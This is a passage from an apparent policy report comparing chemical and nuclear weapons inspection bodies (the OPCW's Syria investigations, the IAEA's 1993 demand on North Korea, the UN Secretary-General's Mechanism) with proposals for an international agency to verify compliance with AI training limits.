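| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | January 2026 | 9 years 3 months | Syrian air force used chlorine, injuring 35 named people |

The team completed its most recent investigation without visiting the scene. Its fifth report, OPCW (2026), concludes that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital in Kafr Zeita. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. The cylinder had been in OPCW storage since April 2017, so they could measure it and have laboratories examine its corrosion, paint and brass valve for traces of chlorine. An outside specialist ran more than 40,000 computer simulations of the cylinder's fall to find which heights and speeds matched the damage.

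The team tested these results against four scenarios. In two of them, someone had staged the scene, either by placing an old cylinder beside real victims or by filming actors around an empty one. The conclusion rests on "reasonable grounds", which is well below the standard of proof in a criminal court. According to the report, the team cannot make a final finding that Syria broke the Convention, which is a matter for the member states.

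### The objections of Syria and Russia

Syria under President Bashar al-Assad denied the allegations. It called the Saraqib report "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*, and argued that a gas attack on an open valley like the one at Kafr Zeita would have been militarily futile. The IIT responded by asking for evidence in a letter of June 2024. Syria did not answer, and the IIT found no concrete information to support the government's account.

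Russia objected to the 2018 decision on legal grounds, arguing that the Convention gives the OPCW no power to attribute attacks and that doing so intrudes on the Security Council's role. Supporters answered that the treaty makes the conference of all members responsible for overseeing its implementation and reviewing compliance. The Russian argument has some merit, since the treaty's text does not create an attribution team. But the 82 states that supported the decision were entitled to interpret their own agreement, and the team's findings are not binding.

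The complaint about evidence is more serious. Russia and Syria said that the investigators had not visited key sites and had relied on samples from groups hostile to the government, so nobody could be sure where the samples had been. The IIT acknowledges this weakness. It therefore requires photographs, video, forensic analysis or testimony to support material that others collected, and it bases its conclusions on how well all the evidence fits together. Syria was also in a poor position to complain, because it had refused the IIT entry.

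The Douma case caused the OPCW the most trouble, although the FFM did reach the site. In 2019 internal documents leaked, including an engineering assessment by an inspector who thought somebody had probably placed the cylinders by hand. Russia cited them as proof that the agency had suppressed dissent. An inquiry ordered by the Director-General concluded in 2020 that the two former staff members involved had lacked access to much of the later evidence. The IIT then examined the theory that the attack was staged, with help from outside experts, and rejected it after a two-year investigation described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The IIT's investigation answered the technical question better than the inquiry had, but its findings came nearly four years after the leak.

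The charge of one-sidedness is harder to sustain, because the team also blamed Islamic State, an enemy of Assad, for the attack on Marea. Its staff for the fifth report came from all five of the OPCW's regional groups. In March 2026 a group of governments praised the team as professional and impartial in the French Foreign Ministry's *International Partnership against impunity for the use of chemical weapons* (2026), but they had supported it from the start, so their praise is not independent evidence.

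### What inspectors found in 2026

Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government promised full access. The OPCW returned to Damascus permanently in October 2025. By March 2026 its teams had visited eight undeclared locations and interviewed former weapons experts, who confirmed that the old declarations were incomplete. Despite the government's cooperation, security problems disrupted the work. OPCW (2026) describes a visit to a military base that the agency and the government had postponed in 2025 for security reasons and carried out only in late January. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff 2026) reports that the team had to leave the country on 17 March because of the US-Israeli war against Iran.

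In May, inspectors and Syrian officials recovered more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs from several undeclared sites, along with sarin ingredients and mixing equipment, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the bombs matched the type used at Ltamenah in 2017, and some of the rockets matched the type used at Ghouta in 2013. Syria added 42 bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) adds that in early November inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

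Syria declared 26 locations when it joined in 2013, according to Associated Press (2026). From 2014 the OPCW said repeatedly that it could not confirm this declaration as accurate and complete. The bombs proved that its doubts were justified, but the weapons had stayed hidden for 12 years even though the agency strongly suspected the declaration was false. The difference in 2025 was that the government gave the inspectors access, witnesses and more than 60,000 pages of documents, not that the inspectors had become more skilled.

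The matching bombs strengthen the Ltamenah findings somewhat, because they show that the government's undeclared stocks included the same type of weapon. They don't identify who dropped the bombs in 2017. They also didn't persuade Russia, whose delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was assigning blame without adequate investigation (United Nations, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). Most members disagreed, and in July they restored the voting rights that Syria had lost in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, still doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible, partly because of Israeli air strikes on the old sites.

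### The demand that North Korea refused in 1993

Under its standard agreements with states, the IAEA can demand a special inspection if it thinks the information it has is inadequate. Because the agency makes the demand, no government has to accuse another. That removes one of the obstacles that have kept states from using challenge inspections.

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors then wiped surfaces in the plant and sent the samples to laboratories. After separation, plutonium produces another element, americium-241, at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples indicated several operations between 1989 and 1991. North Korea had apparently made more plutonium than it declared, though nobody could say how much.

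Waste from the undeclared operations could have settled the matter, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that appeared to store it. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, demanded access to both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. The IAEA's board looked at the photographs in a closed session and on 25 February gave North Korea a month to comply.

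On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was the basis for the inspections. The board declared it in breach of its obligations on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council. The Council's resolution in May called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions, and China abstained. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

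The evidence deteriorated during the negotiations. In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor and didn't let inspectors set aside the ones they needed to reconstruct the reactor's operating history. An agreement with Washington that October froze the programme but postponed the disputed inspections until construction of two new reactors was well advanced. The agreement collapsed in 2002 with the reactors unfinished, and the special inspection never took place. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

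The fact-finding partly succeeded. The IAEA caught a false declaration within about nine months, using samples from a plant that North Korea had opened to inspectors. The board could also rule on the refusal without knowing how much plutonium was missing, because denying access was itself a breach. But the agency could not force North Korea to let inspectors in, and its demand for access gave North Korea an occasion to threaten to leave the treaty. That may have made the IAEA wary. It has not pressed such a demand on an unwilling state since, even after Syria refused further visits connected with a suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

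An AI agency could probably copy the power to start an inspection on its own initiative. The method the IAEA used to catch North Korea would be harder to copy, because chips carry no equivalent of americium.

### The speed and expertise of a permanent staff

Permanent inspectors can set out quickly. OPCW staff were in Damascus a week after the Douma attack, but security problems kept them from the site until 21 April 2018, another week later. Their final report came out on 1 March 2019, 328 days after the attack. After the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reported in 86 days without visiting the town. Douma took longer partly because it involved chlorine, which is common and leaves traces that are much harder to interpret than those of sarin. The evidence in a dispute about an AI training run would probably also be hard to interpret, as it was in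 the chlorine case.

The nine years at Kafr Zeita are a poor measure of how fast the staff worked. The FFM took more than five years to report, and the IIT did not open its investigation until March 2024, finishing 21 months later. A backlog of cases, a war and an obstructive government account for much of the rest. Still, the IIT's own work took far longer than the treaty's 39 days for a challenge inspection. Its first report came about ten months after the team began work, and the Douma and Kafr Zeita investigations took close to two years each. The comparison is a little unfair, because a challenge inspection determines what is at a site today, while attribution means reconstructing an old attack. A dispute about a finished training run would involve both tasks.

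The record on expertise is better. The OPCW keeps trained inspectors, secure storage and a network of designated laboratories that follow common rules, which is why a cylinder it received in 2017 was still usable as evidence several years later. Challenge inspectors would come from the staff who carry out routine inspections, so they would stay in practice even when there were no disputes. An AI agency without routine work would have trouble keeping people who can read a training log, because the industry could pay them more.

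However, the permanent staff did not have every skill it needed. For Kafr Zeita, the IIT hired nine outside experts in fields such as munitions, ballistics and toxicology. Chemists who can verify the destruction of a stockpile don't necessarily know how to interview witnesses or trace a chain of command. Seven years after the team began, the OPCW is still training its staff in investigative work and revising their job descriptions.

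Money also limits what a standing agency can do. According to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch 2026), the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its share. Its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, called the situation precarious, and the agency may have to pause the destruction of weapons in Syria, where the government is now willing to let it work.

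## Proposals for an investigative arm in an AI agency

Several proposals for an AI agency are meant to correct weaknesses in the OPCW and the IAEA, such as slow access to suspected sites and the need for one state to accuse another. The evidence here comes mainly from these proposals, which nobody has tried, with arms control as a comparison.

The most detailed text is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, which also supplied the training limit in the test case. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

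### From complaint to inspection

Two bodies would run the treaty. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would approve inspections, set the budget and rule on violations. The Coalition Technical Body would employ the specialists and be led by a Director-General, whom the Council would appoint for four years and could recall.

An accuser begins the process under Article XI by notifying the accused state, the Director-General and the Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to provide clarification. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too many because digital developments spread quickly.

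If the accuser isn't satisfied with the answer, it can turn to the Council. The Council shares any relevant information it holds, and can tell the technical body to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The accuser can also request a challenge inspection under Article X, which requires credible information about dangerous AI activities. The Council can also act without a complaint if the technical body's analysts find something suspicious. All Council members must agree to any inspection, so the United States and China would each have a veto.

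Once the Council calls an inspection, the host state must give access to the AI site within 24 hours, whereas access to an undeclared chemical site can take 108 hours from the inspectors' arrival. During the wait, officials from a member state can watch the AI site and inspect people and vehicles as they leave. That would make it harder for an employee to walk out with a copy of a model, but the operator could still delete logs or send files over the network.

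The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved people, which should save time. No state would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year, counting requests from all accusers, unless the Council raised the limit. The inspectors would give the Council only information relevant to the agreement.

An accuser that went through every step could have inspectors inside about six days after complaining, plus the time the Council took to decide. Articles X and XI set no deadline for that decision and don't specify how long the team can stay, which records it can open or when it must report. Negotiators would need to settle these points as precisely as the chemical treaty does, because an accused state could exploit any gap.

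Delay would be more dangerous under this draft than under the chemical treaty, because Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against a state credibly suspected of working towards superintelligence. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues hope their timetable is fast enough that states will wait for a ruling before acting. A state that thinks another has misused Protective Actions can complain through the same procedure.

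### What the inspectors would have to prove

Much of the draft's value for fact-finding comes from provisions outside the inspection articles. The draft bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. If the data centre in the test case were unmonitored, inspectors would only have to show that it contained a cluster above this size, without reconstructing the training run. If the data centre were monitored, the technical body should already have records of how the chips had been used.

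The draft also resolves some possible disputes in advance. It counts operations as their half-precision equivalent or in the number format actually used, whichever gives the higher total, so the accused could not escape the limit by choosing a favourable format. It treats unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.

Treating an unmonitored cluster as a violation in itself would make inspectors' work easier, but it would burden many universities and medium-sized companies. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many of these organizations can afford, and they would all have to keep their chips in monitored facilities.

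### How the technical body and the two powers divide the work

The OPCW sends its own inspectors, but the Coalition Technical Body would rely more on its member states, which would carry out monitoring and inspections with their own capabilities, including their intelligence services. The body would set standards, receive declarations, track chips and combine reports from different sources. When a medium-sized training run needs approval, American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would have to give it in writing. The United States and China would also interview researchers and supply auditors to work inside high-risk organisations.

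The United States and China would also each run an independent verification effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both governments. Scher and colleagues believe the two governments will insist on reaching their own conclusions. They also point out that an international body with enough intelligence-gathering capability to satisfy states would be unprecedented.

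The result is somewhere between a treaty agency and reciprocal inspection. Its practical advantage is that it uses satellites, analysts and informants that the two powers already have. But if American and Chinese officials disagreed about what a site contained, the technical body might have little evidence of its own to settle the dispute. Smaller members would be worse off because they would depend on evidence from two rivals, either of which might be the accused.

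Funding has a similar weakness. Only Council members contribute to the regular budget, so at first the United States and China would pay for all of it. If either fell behind on its payments, as the United States has at the OPCW, the technical body could lose half its income.

The provisions on whistleblowers are a clearer improvement on the older treaties. The technical body would run confidential reporting channels that informants could use anonymously, member states would offer asylum to informants and their families, and retaliation would violate the agreement. Scher and colleagues note that nothing in the nuclear treaty or its inspection system protects informants from their own governments. These provisions could matter a good deal in an AI dispute, because an employee may be the only source on who ordered a training run. An authoritarian government could still punish informants before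 they could leave the country.

### What 33 old treaties can prove

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, ask what kind of inspectorate a multilateral AI treaty would need, drawing on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Their proposal came out of a two-day research sprint held in April 2026 by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which maintains the database.

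Inspectors in the database came from the parties, from an organisation that the treaty created, or from an existing organisation. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Institutional inspectors, meaning those from either kind of organisation, appeared in 4.9% of bilateral cases and 47.4% of multilateral ones. They used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty should have an institutional inspectorate, partly because governments can't easily organise hundreds of mutual inspections and partly because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

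The counts show that negotiators have tended to choose different inspectors for the two kinds of treaty. The difference between 4.9% and 47.4% is large, but the database has only 99 mechanisms, so 4.9% of the bilateral ones can't be more than four. Mechanisms in the same treaty are also not independent, since the same negotiators wrote them. Washington and Moscow wrote many of the best-known bilateral treaties, so one pair of states may account for much of the pattern.

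Counts of this kind also can't show which inspectors worked better. The chemical treaty's procedure for challenge inspections is a compliance mechanism even though no state has used it. Failed negotiations leave no treaty to count, so nobody can tell from the database whether a demand for institutional inspectors contributed to some of those failures. The 47.4% figure is a respectable precedent, but it is less than half and so doesn't establish a rule.

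At least one of the findings needs checking. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, all ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means are in bilateral treaties, and such a clause in a multilateral AI treaty would be novel. But Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is multilateral. That treaty has never entered into force, which might explain the discrepancy.

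The data could even support the opposite design. An agreement that mattered for frontier AI might be multilateral in form but depend on two rival powers, as the draft treaty does. If negotiators followed the pattern of past bilateral treaties, they would have the two powers inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the United States and China would accept a multilateral treaty, but which half of their data applies would depend largely on the answer.

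### Inspections without an accuser

The proposed inspectorate would be a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. It would mainly carry out continuous monitoring, based on the test-ban treaty's worldwide network of 337 facilities. The equivalent network for AI would collect power-grid data, semiconductor export records, cloud usage patterns, and readings that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit a site after an anomaly or at a member state's request, and would routinely visit the most important facilities.

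The most original part is the automatic trigger. If the network detected an unusual pattern of computing, an inspection would follow without any government having to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great-power patron. Under the test-ban treaty, sensors supply evidence, but a member state still has to request an on-site inspection.

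An automatic trigger would remove two of the reasons that challenge inspections go unused. The suspected state would have no accuser to retaliate against, and a visit that found nothing would embarrass nobody. If false alarms were fairly common, an inspection would also carry less stigma, and governments might admit inspectors more readily.

But too many false alarms would make the system unworkable. Suppose the network covered 1,000 large data centres, and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month. Inspectors would make about 120 unnecessary visits a year. The OPCW has roughly 100 inspectors worldwide. Even a 1% rate may be optimistic, since Kimpson's single-chip detector raised a false alarm within hours. A sensible agency would respond to an alarm by requesting logs, and would send a team only if the logs were missing or didn't explain the reading.

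A government that wanted to cheat would also know what the network measured. It could keep a secret site's electricity use below the threshold or supply false grid data, and it would be unlikely to volunteer readings from the chips. The trigger would therefore work best at declared data centres, where the agency would already have other sources of information. Governments would also argue about the thresholds while negotiating the treaty, but that is better than arguing during a dispute, when everyone knows which state a change would help.

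Automatic triggers do not prevent a state from refusing access to inspectors. North Korea refused the IAEA's special inspection, which also did not require an accusation from another state. A trigger could at least make a refusal more informative, because the state could not as easily blame the request on a hostile government.

### The "IAEA for AI"

Politicians and company executives more often call for an "IAEA for AI" than for any particular inspection procedure. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the world may need something like it. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed a US-led global body with China as a member in May. When Altman returned to the subject in July, SiliconANGLE (2026) called enforcement the open question, because companies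 train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into.

The phrase "IAEA for AI" covers several different jobs. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, lists safety standards, inspections, emergency response and the sharing of information and benefits. A body could do most of these without ever investigating a disputed accusation. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, more usefully assesses 24 of the IAEA's verification tools individually for possible use on AI. The special inspection is probably the tool most worth copying for compliance disputes.

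Wasil's case studies support a limited version of the idea, in which inspectors establish facts that governments can use but have no power over what governments do next. In the early 2000s, informants revealed a secret nuclear programme in Iran, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that the country had violated its nuclear obligations. Their findings gave the UN Security Council a basis for sanctions, which led to negotiations and the nuclear deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew from that deal two years later.

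Another of Wasil's examples is more troubling for an AI agency. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but by that November the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into Russia. The OPCW's permanent staff and treaty were not enough to start an investigation into a great power, and great powers are the most likely parties to a serious AI dispute.

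Inspections also can't always reveal intentions. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* describes a "last mile problem": governments broadly agreed on the state of Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. An AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty. It might establish that a company had trained a large model but not what the government planned to do with it. The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by presuming a training run's purpose from its size.

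### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than anyone else in creating an actual organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force.

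WAICO has no investigative role. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article and lists WAICO's functions: matching supply with demand among members, building capacity, coordinating strategies and standards, cooperating on science and open-source software, promoting global governance alongside the UN, and working with other organisations. None of these involves inspecting a site or examining a complaint. The agreement also restricts WAICO to civilian AI, which would exclude many of the data centres that rival powers would worry about most.

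The organisation's Council could perhaps add an investigative body later, since it can create subsidiary bodies and can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. But investigators would need a commitment against which to check members' conduct, and none of the functions Magliveras lists limits what members may train or deploy. He also says the organisation's promoters are mainly interested in Asia and Africa rather than in Western states, so it would be an unlikely place for an American complaint against China.

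Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), published eight days after the signing, argues for a WAICO with binding standards, compliance monitoring and dispute resolution. This would be a different organisation from the one the 29 states agreed to, though it too would leave military AI to separate treaties.

### Who would take the job

Any of these bodies would have to compete with the AI industry for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the annual pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, and that of senior machine-learning engineers at frontier companies at $500,000 to $3 million. They cite no source for either range, so the figures are best treated as rough, but even the lowest figure for engineers is almost four times the highest for inspectors.

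A shortage of suitable people may constrain an inspectorate even more than the cost of paying them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. They also cite David Luan, who was running an Amazon research laboratory in 2025 and thought he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. An inspectorate would need only a few people at that level, because counting chips and copying disks require other skills.

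Higher pay would solve part of the problem. Fifty engineers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, roughly half the OPCW's budget. At the H100 price given in Scher et al., the cluster in the test case cost about $310 million. Governments that thought a treaty was protecting them from catastrophe could afford the salaries, but they might object to paying an inspector several times as much as the head of the agency.

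Another difficulty for the OPCW is that staff can serve for only seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. The problem is clearest in long investigations. An inspector who joined at the time of the Kafr Zeita attack in October 2016 would have had to leave before the attribution team opened its case in March 2024. In AI, however, a limit would have some advantages. The same researchers estimate that methods change every 6 to 24 months, and an engineer who left industry seven years ago might not understand how a current training run works. An AI agency could limit the terms of its technical specialists and let its investigators and evidence managers stay longer.

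Secondment, in which a government or company lends an employee and often keeps paying their salary, would bring in current expertise at little cost. But secondees from one AI developer would enter another developer's data centres while expecting to return to their employer. Restricting what they could work on afterwards would reduce this conflict of interest but make the posts less attractive. Engineers from universities and government testing institutes would have fewer conflicts of interest with companies, although a rival state might suspect them of working for their own government. An agency could train its own hardware engineers and forensic specialists for routine tasks, and borrow a few people with experience training frontier models only when a dispute required them.

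A strict treaty might ease the shortage it created. If governments banned most frontier research, many researchers would need new work, and companies would presumably offer them less. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful employment. An AI inspectorate could hire some of the displaced researchers. A looser agreement that let the industry keep growing would not make recruitment easier in this way.

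### Whether the monitors should also investigate

The draft treaty and the Uppsala proposal both give routine monitoring and the investigation of suspected violations to the same organisation, without discussing whether to separate them. The main practical argument for combining them is that staff who visit a data centre every few months know its normal electricity use, network layout and managers, and can tell more quickly than strangers when something has changed. In 1992 the IAEA found the errors in North Korea's declaration because its inspectors had taken samples during ordinary visits. Routine work would also keep investigators in practice, as it does at the OPCW, and there are probably too few experts to staff two agencies well.

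However, an investigation may have to examine the agency's own mistakes. If a forbidden run took place at a monitored site, someone should ask why the monitors missed it, and the monitors' colleagues are poorly placed to do so. After OPCW inspectors reported nothing amiss at Barzah in 2017, a second OPCW visit would have had to start from the organisation's own clean report.

An agency that depends on a state's daily cooperation also has a reason to avoid confronting it. The IAEA's caution about special inspections since 1993 fits this explanation, though it could equally reflect doubt that a demand would succeed. Investigations can also damage an agency's other work. Russia's attacks on the OPCW's attribution findings became attacks on the whole organisation, and an AI agency that accused a major power might lose access to sites it had been monitoring without trouble.

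A separate agency would still face some of these problems, because it would need the monitors' records and the accused state's permission to enter. The better compromise is probably a separate investigation unit inside the agency, with its own budget and a head whom the governing council could not dismiss during a case. The unit could use the monitors' data, but inspectors who had certified a site would not investigate it. If the agency's monitoring were in question, outside experts could lead the inquiry.

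## The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism for chemical and biological weapons

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism relies on experts who have other jobs, rather than on permanent inspectors like those of a treaty agency. The Secretary-General can send these experts without a vote when a UN member asks, but he cannot force a country to admit them.

The evidence here comes entirely from arms control, and nearly all of it from chemical weapons cases. No Secretary-General has used the mechanism for a suspected biological attack, although its staff now prepare mainly for such a case.

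### Origins in the Iran-Iraq war

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it created no body to check whether anyone had used them. In the early 1980s the General Assembly asked for an inquiry into American claims that Soviet-backed forces were using toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The UN's experts could not enter those countries and reached no firm conclusion.

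Iraq's attacks on Iran produced much better evidence. Iran complained to the UN in November 1983, and in March 1984 the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, sent four specialists on his own authority. They spent six days in Iran and reported the same month that aerial bombs had delivered mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. Access was easy because the attacks had taken place on Iranian territory and Iran wanted the world to know about them.

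Investigations continued every year until the war ended in 1988. The 1984 report did not name the attacker, but the 1986 team concluded unanimously that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons against Iranian forces. The findings did little to restrain Iraq, which killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas at Halabja in March 1988.

By then the General Assembly had turned this practice into a standing arrangement. In resolution 42/37 C, of 30 November 1987, it asked the Secretary-General to investigate whenever any member state reported a possible use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons that might violate the Geneva Protocol or customary international law. It also asked him to draw up guidelines and keep lists of experts and laboratories. On 26 August 1988, six days after the ceasefire between Iran and Iraq, the Security Council adopted resolution 620, which encouraged him to carry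 out such investigations promptly.

Neither resolution requires a Security Council vote to start an investigation, so no permanent member can block one from starting. Both resolutions apply only to the use of weapons, so a state cannot invoke the mechanism over suspicions that a rival is secretly developing or storing them.

The first serious setback came within weeks of resolution 620. In September 1988, several Western governments and Japan asked for an investigation of reported Iraqi gas attacks on Kurdish villages. Iraq refused to admit a team, and so did Turkey, where many survivors had fled, so Pérez de Cuéllar could do nothing more.

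### From a state's report to a finding

Six experts, including one American and one Soviet, finished the guidelines in August 1989. The United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989, A/44/561) contains the text. The General Assembly endorsed the guidelines in 1990.

The procedure begins when a member state reports an alleged attack, whether or not that state was the victim. The report should include, as far as possible, 14 types of information, such as the location, the weather, the kind of weapon, the victims' symptoms and any samples.

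The Secretary-General then assesses whether this information is sufficient, conclusive and credible. He can do this alone or with expert consultants, senior specialists in fields such as law, science and military affairs. If the report is unclear, he asks the accuser for clarification. He should send a team whenever the information warrants it. He can decline if serious doubts remain, or if so much time has passed that nobody could establish the facts objectively, but he should explain his decision to the accuser.

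If the Secretary-General goes ahead with an investigation, he picks a team of qualified experts, the specialists on the roster who do the fieldwork. Meanwhile, the host state should secure the site and locate victims and witnesses. It should let the team bring its equipment through customs without inspection, move freely for the purposes of the investigation, and interview anyone it thinks necessary. The host can send an observer with the team, and can have duplicates of the samples if this doesn't interfere with the investigation. A host that disputes the result can then test the same material in its own laboratory.

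Under the sampling rules, the best evidence is a sample that team members collected themselves and kept in their custody throughout. They should also collect uncontaminated control samples from nearby and label them so that laboratories can't tell them from the other samples. If a laboratory then reported nerve agent in a control sample, the team would know the laboratory had made a mistake. The team divides the samples into three sets where possible and sends them to three laboratories. Two begin work immediately, and the third normally does so only if their results conflict or are inconclusive.

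The team's final report should describe its evidence and methods and state how far the team has substantiated the allegation. Any team member can add a dissent. The expert consultants can review the report, and the Secretary-General gives the results to all UN members. The experts and laboratory staff should keep what they learn confidential until publication, after which the host's rivals can read the findings.

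The guidelines contain only four time limits in hours, three of which apply "if possible". Later steps have none.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Accuser answers a request for clarification | 24 to 36 hours |
| Secretary-General decides whether to investigate at the site | 24 hours after the report arrives, if possible |
| Team leaves for the site | 48 hours after the decision, if possible |
| Member states supply equipment | 48 hours after the Secretary-General's request, if possible |
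| Host admits the team and gives access to the site | No number of hours; access should be "rapid" |
| Laboratories complete their analysis | None |
| Team completes its final report | No number of days; as early as possible |
| Secretary-General reports to all members | No number of days; promptly |

Under the guidelines, a team could leave within three days of an accusation, or about four and a half if the Secretary-General first had to wait for clarification. The guidelines set firm time limits for the steps that the UN and the accuser control, but none for the step that the accused state is most likely to delay. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, regulates a challenge inspection from the first request to the final report.

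### Why a state can refuse

The six experts discussed how to get the strongest possible commitment from states to admit investigators while respecting their sovereign rights. They recommended that any state permit an investigation on its territory if asked. But they acknowledged that states were free to accept or ignore the guidelines, which they described as "recommendations only".

The General Assembly endorsed the mechanism's procedures, but they are not binding because the Assembly cannot oblige its members to follow them. A state that turns an investigation team away may look guilty, but it has not broken a promise to admit one. By contrast, states that join the Chemical Weapons Convention promise to admit inspectors.

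If the team cannot safely reach the site, the guidelines let the Secretary-General look for evidence in a neighbouring country, where there may be refugees or samples. This is useful for gas attacks, because victims carry traces of the chemical in their blood and can take that evidence across a border. It would have helped in 1988 if Turkey had agreed to it. If a search there fails too, he can publish an assessment of the accuser's information, making clear that nobody has verified it. The guidelines also say he should be ready to send a team later if conditions change.

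### The roster and who pays for it

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) maintains the mechanism. Its newsletter, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), lists 660 qualified experts, 131 expert consultants and 97 analytical laboratories on the roster as of December 2025. Governments nominate all of them and can add or update names at any time.

The roster of 660 people is large compared with the number needed for one investigation, but readiness depends more on how many of them could leave their jobs at two days' notice, possibly for a war zone. UNODA tests this with an annual call-out exercise, most recently in September 2025. Governments can ask how their own experts and laboratories responded. The newsletter doesn't include an overall response rate, so the size of the roster is weak evidence of readiness.

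The training is practical, but it reaches few people at a time. In October 2025 UNODA held its first refresher course, in Thailand, mainly for experts who had completed their basic training more than five years earlier. Twelve experts then took a course on working safely in the field, which covered first aid and what to do if captured. In November, 15 experts at a course in Italy practised collecting evidence from contaminated scenes, and another 15 at a course in Germany learned to sample and transport dangerous substances. The last three courses had 42 places in total, or about 6% of the number of qualified experts.

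Laboratories also take part in exercises that test whether they can identify biological agents correctly. These exercises are important because a disputed finding would depend on the laboratories' reputation. Under the guidelines, however, the Secretary-General's advisers should share their overall assessment of the laboratories' performance only with him, so an accused state could not easily check it.

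UNODA plans workshops to attract nominations from regions it considers under-represented, including Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Because of this imbalance, a government in one of these regions might complain during a dispute that its rivals' allies had supplied most of the investigators, even if every investigator was competent and honest.

The more immediate problem is funding, because the mechanism's activities depend on donors. Canada and the United Kingdom funded most of the courses in late 2025, and Germany and the United States have supported related workshops. UNODA warned in January 2026 that funding for the year had become less predictable and that it might have to reduce its activities. Its newsletter names five people on the team that supports the mechanism, one of whom heads the whole branch for weapons of mass destruction. The mechanism costs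 far less than the OPCW, but its preparations can lapse in any year when donors have other priorities.

Most of the recent preparation concerns biological weapons because the Biological Weapons Convention has no treaty agency. This makes the mechanism the only international procedure for investigating alleged biological attacks, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. The OPCW is responsible for chemical weapons cases unless they involve a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

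### Mozambique and Azerbaijan, 1992

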